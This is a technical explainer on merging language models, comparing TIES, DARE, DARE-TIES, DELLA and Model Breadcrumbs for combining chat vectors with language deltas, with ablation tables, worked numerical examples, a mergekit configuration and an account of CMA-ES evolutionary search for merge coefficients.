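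People who merge downloaded models often have no held-out data for tuning, so Yadav and colleagues tested TIES with the density fixed at 20% and $\lambda$ at 1 against task arithmetic at its recommended coefficient of 0.4. TIES did better on three of the four sets of fully fine-tuned models, by as much as 12 points on the smaller CLIP. On T5-base it did worse, scoring 69.7 to task arithmetic's 73.2. TIES was also less sensitive to the scaling factor. Over the ranges they tried on T5 models, accuracy varied from 68% to 75% with TIES and from 55% to 75% with task arithmetic. Since both methods peaked at about 75%, much of the advantage of TIES in that test was that a badly chosen coefficient reduced accuracy less.

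The advantage also depended on the number of deltas. When Yadav and colleagues merged two T5-large models, both TIES and task arithmetic kept nearly all of the separate models' accuracy, while plain averaging lost about 10%. Task arithmetic did worse than TIES only as they added more tasks. Merging a chat vector with a language delta involves only two deltas, so these tests give little reason to expect a large gain from TIES. However, the tasks were narrow, and a chat vector and a language delta might interfere more than two T5 tasks do.

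TIES also showed less benefit in later tests on larger models. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) found that TIES and plain averaging performed similarly on large instruction-tuned models.

### How much each step contributes

Yadav and colleagues removed one step at a time and measured accuracy on validation data.

| Version | T5-base | T0-3B with (IA)³ |
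|---|---|---|
| Full TIES | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| Without trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Without sign election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Averaging over trimmed entries too | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Without scaling ($\lambda=1$) | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Removing sign election lowered scores by 1.4 and 1.1 points. Scores fell further with the two changes that mainly affect the size of the merged delta. They fell by 1.9 and 3.2 points when the average included the trimmed zeros, which shrinks the merged entries, and by 2.5 and 5.2 points when $\lambda$ was fixed at 1. Much of TIES's performance therefore comes from how strongly it applies the deltas, which task arithmetic can also adjust through its coefficients.

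In a newer ablation, *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) merges four specialist versions of an encoder, a model that reads an input and makes a decision in a single pass. Trimming without sign election kept 31% of the specialists' gains, and sign election without trimming kept 59%. TIES, which uses both steps, kept 76% at its best setting, a density of 20% and a scale of 1.5, but only 36% at the same density and a scale of 0.5. Scale made about as much difference as the choice of steps, and some of TIES's lead may come from trying it at several scales.

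Other experiments by Yadav and colleagues give better evidence that signs matter. They reversed the signs of some entries in individual (IA)³ deltas. Accuracy fell steadily as they reversed more of the largest 20% or 30% of entries, while reversing the rest had little effect. They also trained one model on all eleven tasks together and used the signs of its delta in place of the elected ones. This raised the merged model's score from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1.

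The correct signs evidently help, but the vote by size often fails to find them. They can't normally come from joint training, since the reason for merging is to avoid it. Yadav and colleagues instead tried training a joint model on only 32 examples per task to estimate the signs. The merge improved to 67.7 when this training started from the average of the parents, but only to 66.5 when it started from scratch.

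The meaning of a sign conflict is also unclear. Yadav and colleagues compared ten public versions of the language model BERT, all fine-tuned on the same task, and found about as many sign conflicts among them as among models fine-tuned on different tasks. They suggest that large networks can learn a task in many ways, so separate training runs can change the same weight in opposite directions even when the task is the same.

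### Two deltas have no majority

With three or more deltas, several small entries can together outweigh a larger one of the opposite sign. For example, entries of $+0.5$, $-0.3$ and $-0.3$ add up to $-0.1$, so TIES elects the negative sign and the merged entry is $-0.3$. This cannot happen with two deltas, and McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, describes the simpler rule that results. TIES averages the two trimmed entries if they have the same sign and keeps only the one larger in magnitude if their signs differ. If only one entry survived trimming, TIES keeps it unchanged. *SimMerge* (2026) uses a close variant with a fixed threshold in place of a density.

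The outcome therefore depends on how long the deltas are. Doubling the language delta in the example gives $(-1.0, 1.8, 0.8, 1.4)$. Trimming compares entries only within a delta, so it removes the same entry as before. The trimmed sums are now $(-0.2, 1.8, 0.5, 0.8)$, and the merged delta is

$$(-1.0,\ 1.8,\ 0.5,\ 1.4).$$

In both sign conflicts, TIES elects the sign opposite to the chat vector's and drops the chat vector's entry. This removes its largest entry, $0.8$ at weight 1, and leaves only the $0.5$ at weight 3.

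Plain addition gives $(-0.2, 1.7, 1.3, 0.8)$ for the same deltas. The language delta dominates this result too, but the sum still includes the whole chat vector. TIES deletes the entries that lose the sign election, so it may work less well than addition when deltas differ in length. This would help explain why one overlong delta hurt TIES more than task arithmetic in the CLIP merges by Yoshida and colleagues.

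Trimming increases the longer delta's advantage in sign conflicts. Suppose that the entries of both deltas are independent and normally distributed around zero, and that the language delta is twice as long as the chat vector. Without trimming, the chat vector has the larger entry in about 30% of conflicts. At a density of 20%, it has the larger entry in only about 1%, because few of the surviving entries within a delta are twice as large as others. Real deltas may have more extreme entries, in which case the shorter delta would have the larger entry more often.

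Low density also makes conflicts rarer. If trimming keeps 20% of each delta and the two selections are independent, both entries survive at 4% of the weights and have opposite signs at about 2%. Sign election then affects only about a tenth of the chat vector's surviving entries, and elsewhere TIES mostly adds two sparse deltas. At a density of 75%, both entries survive at 56% of the weights and conflict at about 28%. The true figures will be higher if training changes the same weights most in both models.

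McClendon considers the choice between conflicting entries arbitrary when deltas are nearly perpendicular. He used reinforcement learning to train one version of Qwen3-8B on easier tasks and another on harder ones, all from AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step digital chores. The deltas had a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, and their signs agreed about as often as expected by chance. Neither the TIES merge nor a merge that ignored signs performed significantly differently from a model trained on both sets of tasks. With 168 test tasks and success rates of 12% to 16%, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

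In Yadav and colleagues' test with reversed signs, large entries mattered more than small ones within a single delta. But the larger of two entries from different deltas doesn't necessarily matter more, because a delta's size also depends on settings such as the learning rate.

Coefficients can correct the imbalance if they enter the vote. The original method applies one factor, $\lambda$, after the election, so it can't favour either delta. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a version with a coefficient $\alpha_i$ for each delta:

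$$\gamma^p=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\hat\delta_i^{\,p}\Big).$$

A coefficient then affects which sign is elected as well as how strongly a delta counts. In the original example, with the chat vector's coefficient at 1, the sign at weight 1 flips when the language delta's coefficient passes 1.6. If the coefficients also scale the entries in the average, the merged entry jumps from $+0.8$ to about $-0.8$. Under plain addition, the same small adjustment to the coefficient would barely change the weight.

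Choosing the scaling factor $\lambda$ involves a compromise, because TIES averages two entries that agree but keeps an entry that stands alone at full size. The average is half the sum, so setting $\lambda=2$ restores the sum where the deltas agree but doubles every other surviving entry. In Yadav and colleagues' two-task merges, the best values of $\lambda$ were mostly between 1.5 and 2 for TIES, compared with 0.9 to 1 for task arithmetic.

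Published formulas for the averaging step also differ. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, divide by the total number of parents instead of the number that agree with the elected sign. With two deltas, this halves every entry where one delta was trimmed or the two have opposite signs, so the merged delta in the example becomes $(0.4, 0.45, 0.25, 0.35)$. A $\lambda$ that works with one formula may therefore be too small or too large for the other.

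### Deltas that share a chat vector

Averaging gives TIES some protection against counting the chat vector twice. Suppose that the parents are skill models trained from the same chat model but measured from the base, so that each delta is $\tau+s_i$. At any weight where at least one entry survives and matches the elected sign, the merged entry is

$$\frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{i\in A^p}(\tau^p+s_i^p)=\tau^p+\frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{i\in A^p}s_i^p.$$

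This average contains the chat vector once, however many parents there are. In the earlier example with a mathematics model and a code model, plain addition gave a weight of 0.63. If both entries survive trimming, TIES instead averages $+0.08$ and $+0.05$, which gives 0.565, close to the 0.57 obtained by measuring from the chat model.

The protection is incomplete, because $\lambda$ multiplies the chat vector too, and $\lambda=2$ brings back the second copy. Averaging also weakens the skills, since each keeps only half its strength where two entries agree in sign. Trimming can do further harm because it ranks entries by the size of $\tau+s_i$. If the chat vector is much larger than the skills, TIES keeps the weights that chat training changed most and may discard those that matter for mathematics or code. A parent trained from the base doesn't contain the chat vector, and averaging its entry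 with one that does halves the chat vector's share. Measuring each delta from the model where its training started avoids these problems.

### Merges with a single delta

If a merge has only one delta, the elected sign is always that delta's own sign, and the average of one entry is the entry itself. Only trimming and scaling remain:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\hat\delta.$$

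Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, describe such a case. They wanted to restore language skills that Mistral had lost when its training as part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, changed its weights. They ran TIES with LLaVA's language weights as the reference and Mistral as the only other model, and they note that the sign election had no effect. (Their printed formula subtracts the models in the opposite order, but the merged model's language scores approach Mistral's as the coefficient grows.)

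At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K rose from 32.8% to 43.1%, higher than Mistral's own 39.5%. Accuracy on GQA, a test about images, rose from 55.1% to 59.8%. At 0.5, GQA accuracy fell to 14.1%. The gains at 0.1 are not evidence for or against sign election.

Merges that restore chat abilities can have the same structure. *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024) describes using TIES to combine a model after continued pretraining with the instruct model. Its printed configuration lists only one model besides the reference, with a density of 0.75, so there were no sign conflicts to resolve either. For TIES to settle conflicts between a chat vector and a language delta, the builder has to compute both from the base model and include both as parents.

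### Electing signs between a language and a task

Most tests of TIES merge deltas for different tasks. In *DeltaMerge-LowRes*, Ha Xuan, Le and Tran-Truong (2026) instead merged a language delta with a task delta, which is closer to adding a chat vector to a language model. They trained language deltas on unlabelled text in four African languages, and task deltas on 256 labelled English examples per task. Their version, cross-axis TIES, trims both deltas to 20% and elects a sign between them.

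Summaries were scored with chrF, which measures how much their short character sequences overlap with those of a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Joint trimming" in the table keeps the 20% of weights where the two deltas' combined size is largest and adds the deltas at those weights without electing signs.

| Summarisation (chrF) | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Yoruba | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
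| Task delta alone | 2.14 | 17.30 | 16.85 | 18.91 | 13.80 |
| Plain addition | 7.51 | 14.45 | 17.98 | 10.62 | 12.64 |
| Joint trimming | 9.95 | 17.20 | 19.01 | 16.73 | 15.72 |
| Cross-axis TIES | 11.58 | 21.19 | 23.76 | 17.84 | 18.59 |

TIES beat addition in every language, by 4 to 7 points. In Yoruba, though, leaving out the language delta worked best. Ha Xuan and colleagues suspect that this delta was noisy, because they had only about 5 million tokens of Yoruba text, compared with 25 million of Swahili. Joint trimming accounts for about half of the average gain over addition, so the gain can't all come from sign election. The comparison isn't exact, since joint trimming and TIES select different weights and combine the entries differently.

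Ha Xuan and colleagues interpret sign election as a filter that keeps only changes that help both the language and the task. They acknowledge that their experiments can't test this interpretation separately, but they expect sign election to matter most for summarisation, where the model needs both abilities for each word it writes. With two deltas, however, TIES doesn't filter this way, because it keeps the larger change when the deltas conflict and keeps any entry that appears in only one delta.

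The benefit didn't extend to classifying news articles by topic, where TIES scored 52.10, plain addition 52.56 and the task delta alone 52.90. TIES did make the classifier's stated confidence match its accuracy more closely. On recognising names in text, all three methods scored between 66.0 and 66.6. On question answering, TIES scored 22.05 against 21.26 for addition and 19.73 for the task delta alone, but these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the individual results.

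The summarisation gains also call for some caution. The scores for addition and for the task delta alone come from one training run per language, whereas those for TIES are averages of three. The three TIES runs differed by at most about 1.6 points within a language, so chance could explain gaps of 4 to 7 points only if it affected addition much more strongly. The scaling coefficients are a more serious concern, because they came from a fixed formula and addition might have come closer to TIES with better ones.

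The models were also small and had no chat training. Ha Xuan and colleagues used mT5-base for summaries and XLM-R-base, which can't generate text, for the other tasks. They didn't test whether the ranking holds for models with 7 billion parameters or more. A task delta trained on 256 examples of one task is also much narrower than a chat vector.

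## DARE and other ways of pruning deltas

TIES keeps the largest entries of each delta and discards the rest. DARE, short for "drop and rescale", discards entries at random, regardless of size. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that a fine-tuned model could often lose 90% of its delta this way and perform about as well as before. They expected the thinned deltas to interfere with one another less when merged.

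### Dropping and rescaling

DARE sets each entry $\delta$ of a delta to zero with probability $p$, called the drop rate, and divides the survivors by $1-p$:

$$\hat\delta=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p,\\[2pt] \delta/(1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p.\end{cases}$$

A drop rate of 0.9 corresponds to a density of 10%. The division makes up for the missing entries, so the mean stays the same:

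$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\delta]=(1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-p}=\delta.$$

The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\delta)=(1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{(1-p)^2}-\delta^2=\delta^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p=0.9$, an entry of 0.8 becomes 0 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1. Its mean is still 0.8, but its standard deviation is 2.4, three times the original entry.

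So hardly any weight ends up near its trained value. A model can tolerate this because each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of weights, each multiplied by an input $x_j$, and the errors partly cancel. The variance of the total error in one output is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j(\delta_j x_j)^2.$$

If 4,096 entries all push an output in the same direction by the same amount, the typical error at $p=0.9$ is $3/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 5% of the delta's total effect on that output. If the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, the error can be three times as large as the delta's effect. Even an error that large may do little damage, because the base model's weights contribute to the same output and are usually much larger than the delta.

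In a merge, DARE prunes each delta independently. At $p=0.9$, two deltas both keep their entries at $0.1\times0.1=1\%$ of the weights, only one does at 18%, and neither does at 81%. Yu and colleagues hypothesize that the deltas interfere less because they overlap at so few weights.

However, the survivors are also ten times as large. Adding two pruned deltas gives, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\delta_1+\hat\delta_2]=\delta_1+\delta_2,$$

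which is the same as adding them unpruned. If two entries cancel under plain addition, they still cancel on average under DARE. Combined with task arithmetic, random dropping therefore gives the plain sum plus noise, and it's not obvious why that should reduce interference.

### The original experiments

Yu and colleagues tested DARE on fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, Llama 2 and Code Llama, which are now old models. They tried drop rates from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, and also 99%. Most of the models lost little performance at 90%, and larger models tolerated higher rates. At 99%, the 70-billion-parameter version of the mathematics model WizardMath still performed well, but the 7- and 13-billion versions failed.

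WizardLM-70B, which was trained to follow general instructions, is an exception. At a drop rate of 90%, it got much worse on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's. Yu and colleagues suggest that following general instructions needs more of the delta than mathematics does, and that the delta's entries depend more on one another. A chat vector may therefore tolerate less dropping than the delta for a narrow skill.

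Rescaling was essential, since dropping even 30% or 40% of the delta entries without it made the models noticeably worse. In WizardMath-7B, rescaling kept the cosine similarity between the new hidden states and the originals above 0.95 even at a drop rate of 90%, but without it the similarity fell to about 0.85 at a drop rate of 50% and 0.68 at 90%.

In most of the comparisons, especially at high drop rates, DARE also beat magnitude pruning, which keeps the largest entries, as TIES does. Rescaling doesn't fix magnitude pruning. At a drop rate of 70%, adding rescaling cut a 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 46.7% to 0.4%. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the largest 30% already hold about 58% of the total magnitude, so dividing them by 0.3 nearly doubles the delta's total magnitude.

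Only the delta can be pruned this heavily. When Yu and colleagues instead dropped 10% of WizardMath-13B's complete weights, its GSM8K score fell from 64.2% to 0.4%.

The merges use three 13-billion-parameter models trained from Llama 2: WizardLM, WizardMath and a code model. WizardLM's delta is a chat vector, so these merges combine a chat vector with skill deltas. Each cell of the table gives the score without DARE, then the score with it.

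| Merge | AlpacaEval | GSM8K (arithmetic) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM + WizardMath, addition | 67.0 / 67.5 | 66.3 / 66.3 | 28.7 / 26.8 | 30.6 / 32.4 |
| WizardLM + WizardMath, TIES | 68.6 / 68.7 | 15.8 / 36.2 | 37.8 / 36.6 | 35.6 / 37.0 |
| All three, addition | 69.0 / 69.3 | 58.5 / 56.5 | 18.3 / 23.2 | 29.8 / 31.6 |
| All three, TIES | 65.9 / 72.5 | 62.6 / 58.0 | 22.0 / 29.3 | 30.4 / 31.4 |

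Before merging, WizardLM scored 67.2 on AlpacaEval, and WizardMath scored 64.2 on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues highlight that merges with DARE beat these original models. For example, merging WizardLM with WizardMath improved on WizardMath's GSM8K score by 3.18%. But plain addition without DARE did just as well on GSM8K, so the improvement came from merging, not from DARE. When used with addition, DARE raised some scores slightly and lowered others slightly. The largest difference was 4.9 points on HumanEval, or eight of its 164 problems.

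DARE helped TIES more. The TIES merge of WizardLM and the code model scored zero on both code tests, and DARE raised this to 18.3 on HumanEval and 26.4 on MBPP. Yu and colleagues explain that trimming can remove small entries that a model needs. After DARE, the smallest entries are the zeros it created, so trimming removes those and does no further harm. If that's right, DARE mostly protected these merges from TIES's trimming, a step that plain addition doesn't have. TIES with DARE still scored 30 points below addition on GSM8K when merging WizardLM and WizardMath.

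DARE improved merges of smaller encoder models by less than 1% on average when combined with four merging methods, and made them slightly worse with another. Its reputation owed more to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Yu and colleagues used DARE with a drop rate of 50% to merge two 7-billion-parameter models descended from Mistral, and in January 2024 the result ranked first among models of its size. Its average score was 75.49, compared with 75.29 for one of its parents.

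### Why random dropping works

The argument about means explains why a layer's outputs stay roughly the same, but it doesn't directly concern the model's loss. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, approximate the change in loss instead. Let $M_j$ be 1 if DARE drops entry $j$ and 0 if it keeps it, and let $g_j$ be the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as weight $j$ increases. Then

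$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx\sum_j\frac{p-M_j}{1-p}\,\delta_j g_j.$$

Dropping an entry contributes $-\delta_j g_j$, and keeping and enlarging it contributes $\tfrac{p}{1-p}\,\delta_j g_j$. If entries are chosen independently of the products $\delta_j g_j$, these contributions nearly cancel over billions of weights, and the loss barely changes.

This predicts that a systematic selection can be harmless as long as it doesn't depend on the products $\delta_j g_j$. Tang and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose delta from its base is a real chat vector. They used a version of DARE that multiplies the selected entries by a number $k$ instead of zero and rescales the others to compensate. With $k$ between 0.5 and 1.5, random selection gave GSM8K scores of 75% to 76%, and selecting all the negative entries gave 74% to 76%. Selecting the entries with negative products reduced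 the score to 26.8% at $k=0.9$ and to almost zero at the other values.

The last result shows that a biased selection can ruin a model even when it changes each entry only a little. The selection in that test was also unusually harmful, because every edit pushed the loss in the same direction. Ordinary pruning methods don't use gradients, so they would have such a bias only by coincidence.

Tang and colleagues even gave $k$ a negative value, which reverses the signs of randomly chosen entries, and the model still performed about as well as the original as long as the reversals were moderate. They take this as evidence against TIES's assumption that each entry's sign matters. Yadav and colleagues found that reversing the signs of large entries did lower accuracy, but their experiments did not compensate for the reversals. Reversing a random fifth of a delta's entries leaves only 60% of the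 delta on average, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from weakening the delta.

The cancellation relies on gradients, which describe the loss well only for small changes. Expanding the loss one order further adds a term that doesn't cancel. Because DARE's errors are independent with mean zero, the expected extra loss is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j\delta_j^2H_{jj},$$

where $H_{jj}$ is the curvature of the loss along weight $j$. Near a minimum the curvatures are mostly positive, so dropping does harm on average, and the harm grows with the square of the delta's size. A delta ten times as large suffers a hundred times the extra loss at the same drop rate.

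### Deltas that are too large

Yu and colleagues ran into this limit with WizardCoder-Python-13B. Its developers fine-tuned it from Code Llama, which Meta had made by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 on data that included 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Most entries in WizardCoder's delta from Code Llama are below 0.0002. Its delta from Llama 2 also includes the changes from the continued pretraining, and many entries exceed 0.01. Dropping 10% of this larger delta reduced WizardCoder's scores from 63.4% to zero on HumanEval and from 55.4% to zero on MBPP.

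"Language Models are Super Mario" concludes that DARE works when a delta's entries are within about 0.002 of zero and may fail otherwise. It also warns that continued pretraining can quickly bring entries to around 0.03. In WizardLM-13B's chat vector, 80% of the entries are between −0.0016 and 0.0016, which is within the limit. In WizardCoder's delta from Llama 2, 80% are between −0.038 and 0.038, a range about 24 times as wide.

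In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found a similar failure in a mathematics model trained partly on a large corpus of mathematical text. The entries of the model's delta had an average magnitude of 0.017. The unpruned model scored 64.5% on GSM8K.

| Pruning method | 10% dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random dropping without rescaling | 52.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
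| Magnitude pruning | 63.0 | 61.0 | 47.5 |
| WANDA (magnitude times input size) | 63.0 | 62.5 | 54.5 |

Random dropping failed with and without rescaling, so the rescaling factor alone can't explain the failure. Magnitude pruning did much better because it removes the entries that contribute least. DARE therefore outperforms magnitude pruning when the delta is small but does worse when it is large.

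Deng and colleagues also derive a bound on the error in each of a layer's outputs. For drop rates above one half, it grows with $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ and with the size of the products $\delta_jx_j$, as the variance formula above would suggest. This gives a rough way to compare deltas. Suppose that a chat vector tolerates a drop rate of 90%, where $p/(1-p)=9$, and that a language delta is $r$ times as large but otherwise similar. The language delta then has the same noise when

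$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{9}{r^2}.$$

This gives a drop rate of about 26% for a language delta five times as large. It gives less than 2% for the ratio of 24 between WizardCoder and WizardLM, which fits the collapse at 10%. The estimate ignores differences in curvature and in how the entries are distributed, so it can indicate only the order of magnitude.

Language deltas usually come from continued pretraining, so they may not meet the condition that the chat vector meets. They may still be smaller than Code Llama's delta, since Code Llama was trained on 500 billion tokens and teams like Huang and colleagues used a few billion or fewer for a language, but the learning rate also affects a delta's size. Song and Utiyama's DARE merge included two deltas from continued pretraining and still produced a model that wrote working code, so random dropping doesn't always ruin a model when the deltas come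 from such training.

Before merging, builders can check this by looking at the sizes of the language delta's entries, then pruning that delta alone, adding it back to the base model and testing whether the model still writes the language well. If it doesn't, they can leave the language delta unpruned and drop entries only from the chat vector, since DARE doesn't require the same drop rate for both. They can also try magnitude pruning at a moderate density.

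For small deltas at extreme drop rates, Deng and colleagues propose a smaller rescaling factor. At a drop rate of 99%, DARE multiplies the remaining values by 100, but a factor of about 30 worked best for BERT on a sentiment test. A smaller factor makes the delta too weak on average but also reduces the noise. Using one raised BERT's accuracy on this test from 51.0%, roughly chance, to 85.6%, compared with 90.3% without pruning. WizardMath-7B's score on GSM8K rose from zero to 35.6%, compared with 54.9% without pruning. Deng and colleagues chose these factors using labelled validation data. Choosing the factor that least changes the last layer's outputs on one batch of unlabelled text worked nearly as well in both cases.

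These methods let a fine-tuned model keep its skill with fewer delta entries, which saves space when storing many such models. A merged model has a full set of weights however sparse its deltas are, so dropping 99% of the entries helps when merging two deltas only if it also reduces interference.

### Does thinning reduce interference?

*Altair-Nidhogg* tests this directly. The researchers first added the deltas of four specialist encoders at a coefficient of 1, which reduced general accuracy by 9.0 points. Before running DARE, they wrote down that it should recover at least 3 of those points if dropping removes interference. They ran each drop rate with three random selections, and the table shows the averages. The last column gives the share of the specialists' gains that the merge kept.

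| Merge of four specialists | Change in general accuracy | Gains kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition, coefficient 1 | −9.0 | 42% |
| DARE, 50% dropped, coefficient 1 | −9.6 | 44% |
| DARE, 90% dropped, coefficient 1 | −9.5 | 38% |
| Plain addition, coefficient 0.25 | +1.7 | 52% |
| DARE, 90% dropped, coefficient 0.25 | +1.5 | 51% |

DARE recovered none of the lost accuracy, and its results were close to plain addition at both coefficients, as the calculation of the mean predicts. Dropping 90% without rescaling avoided the loss of accuracy but kept only 22% of the gains. On average, that merge equals plain addition at a coefficient of 0.1, so it probably avoided the loss because the deltas were weaker rather than because they overlapped less.

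The test is small and differs from a chat-vector merge. The model has 421 million parameters, chooses among given options and can't write text. Its deltas were measured from an earlier fine-tuned model instead of the original one. The large entries of different deltas also had the same sign 88% of the time, so DARE had few conflicts to remove. The full sum probably failed because it was too strong. A merge with more sign conflicts could behave differently. Still, the calculation of the mean doesn't depend on the signs, and Yu and colleagues' own merges by addition show no consistent benefit either.

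### DARE-TIES

Random dropping could have a larger effect when combined with a step that treats overlapping entries differently. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two common variants. DARE-linear adds the pruned deltas as in task arithmetic. DARE-TIES replaces the trimming step of TIES with DARE's random dropping and keeps the rest of the method.

Sign election matters only where both entries survive. Take two entries $a$ and $b$ with opposite signs, where $a$ is the larger in magnitude, and suppose that both deltas have coefficient 1 and the same drop rate. If both survive, TIES keeps only $a$. If one survives, it goes into the merge unopposed. Averaging over the random choices gives

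$$\mathbb{E}[m]=(1-p)\,a+p\,a+p\,b=a+p\,b.$$

In the earlier example, the chat vector had an entry of 0.8 at weight 1 and the language delta had −0.5. Plain addition gives 0.3 and TIES gives 0.8. DARE-TIES gives 0.35 on average at a drop rate of 90% and 0.55 at 50%. At high drop rates, DARE-TIES is nearly the same as plain addition with noise, because the two entries rarely both survive the dropping. Sign election needs a lower drop rate to have much effect.

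When the language delta has a larger norm than the chat vector, TIES can delete much of the chat vector. With DARE-TIES at a high drop rate, most of the chat vector's surviving entries don't conflict with any surviving language-delta entry, so the merge keeps them. However, a large language delta also adds more noise.

### DELLA and Model Breadcrumbs

DELLA, which Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria introduced in 2024, is a compromise between random dropping and magnitude pruning. It ranks a delta's entries by magnitude and is more likely to drop the smaller ones, as Tang and colleagues describe. It then divides each surviving entry by its probability of survival, which keeps each entry's expected value the same, and elects signs as TIES does.

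DELLA adds less noise than DARE because it drops large entries, which cause most of the noise, less often. For two entries of 0.8 and 0.1, DARE with a drop rate of 90% gives a total variance of $9\times(0.64+0.01)=5.85$. Dropping the larger entry at a rate of 85% and the smaller one at 95% keeps the average rate the same but reduces the total variance to 3.82. However, DELLA may produce more overlaps than DARE if training changed the same weights most in both models.

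Model Breadcrumbs masks the largest and smallest entries of a delta, by magnitude, within each layer, according to *MergePrint* (2024). From the example chat vector (0.8, −0.1, 0.5, −0.6), it would keep 0.5 and −0.6, whereas magnitude pruning at the same density would keep 0.8 and −0.6.

Removing a delta's largest entries limits how far it can move any single weight. In WizardLM-13B's delta, for example, the largest entry is 0.048, about 30 times the value that 90% of the entries stay below. But the largest entries may also be the most important. TIES is based on the assumption that they are, so it keeps the large entries that Model Breadcrumbs removes.

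| Method | Entries it drops | Rescales the survivors | Elects signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | The smallest | No | Yes |
| DARE-linear | Random ones | Yes | No |
| DARE-TIES | Random ones | Yes | Yes |
| DELLA | Random ones, small entries more often | Yes | Yes |
| Model Breadcrumbs | The smallest and largest in each layer | No | No |

### A DARE-TIES configuration

Many builders use mergekit, an open-source program that reads the settings of a merge from a short text file. The Hugging Face user anirvankrishna, in *model_sft_dare*, published a small example from a university course on the safety of generative AI. Its main settings, with the density rounded, are:

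```yaml
merge_method: dare_ties
base_model: Qwen/Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct
parameters:
  density: 0.3
  weight: 1.0
```

The `base_model` field names the reference model, which here is an instruct model despite the field's name. `density` is the share of entries to keep, so 0.3 means a drop rate of 70%. DARE multiplies the entries it keeps by $1/0.3$, or about 3.3, so an entry of 0.003 becomes either 0 or 0.01. `weight` is the delta's coefficient, so lowering it from 1 to 0.5 halves the delta. Lowering the density makes the delta noisier but doesn't weaken it on average.

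The file lists only the reference model and one fine-tuned version of it. This is another merge with a single delta, so despite its name the method is just DARE here.

To combine a chat vector with a language delta, the builder would set `base_model` to the shared base model and list the chat model and the language model, each with its own density and weight. If the language delta is too large for random dropping, it could have a density of 1, which keeps every entry, while the chat vector has a density of 0.3. Both weights could still be 1, but rescaling would make the chat vector's surviving entries 3.3 times as large before the sign election. They would then determine the elected sign more often, which would remove more of the language delta's entries.

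## Searching for merge coefficients by evolution

A DARE-TIES merge of three models has a density and a weight for each parent, or six settings in total. Trying five values of each would require building and testing $5^6=15{,}625$ merges. Builders can also set the values separately for each layer. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model has 32 layers plus its input and output embeddings, so layer-by-layer settings for three parents come to $3\times2\times34=204$ numbers. The settings also depend on one another, since the best weight for a chat vector changes with the size of the other deltas in the merge.

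Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI note in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) that many people regarded merging as a black art that relied on the builder's intuition. They replaced the guesswork with evolutionary merging, in which a program builds many merges, scores each one and proposes new settings near the best. The score that the search tries to raise is called its fitness function.

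### How CMA-ES works

Akiba and colleagues used an algorithm called CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It treats the settings of a merge as a list of numbers $x$ and keeps a normal distribution over such lists. In each round it draws $K$ candidates,

$$x_k=\mu+\sigma z_k,\qquad z_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,C),$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the distribution, $\sigma$ determines how far from it the candidates lie, and the matrix $C$ describes which settings vary together. The program then builds a merged model from each candidate and ranks the models by fitness. The new centre is a weighted average of the best $B$ candidates,

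$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\sum_{i=1}^{B}w_i\,x_{(i)},$$

where $x_{(1)}$ is the best candidate and the weights $w_i$ sum to one and favour the top of the ranking. The matrix moves towards the directions in which the best candidates lay:

$$C_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta)\,C+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{B}w_i\,z_{(i)}z_{(i)}^{\top}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ limits how much one round can change it. The full algorithm also tracks the centre over several rounds, increasing $\sigma$ while the centre keeps moving in the same direction and reducing $\sigma$ when the centre reverses direction.

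If the best candidates all have a high weight for the chat vector and a low weight for the language delta, the entry of $C$ for that pair becomes negative. Later candidates with a higher value for one weight will then usually have a lower value for the other.

CMA-ES needs only the ranking of candidates, not gradients. This suits merging because accuracy changes in discrete steps as individual answers become right or wrong, and sign election causes further abrupt changes.

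Akiba and colleagues started every setting in their search at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1/6. Each round tested $4+\lfloor 3\ln n\rfloor$ candidates for $n$ settings, which is 9 for six settings and 19 for 204. A budget of 1,000 merges therefore allows about 111 rounds for six settings and about 53 for 204. The researchers kept the merge that scored highest on the search problems.

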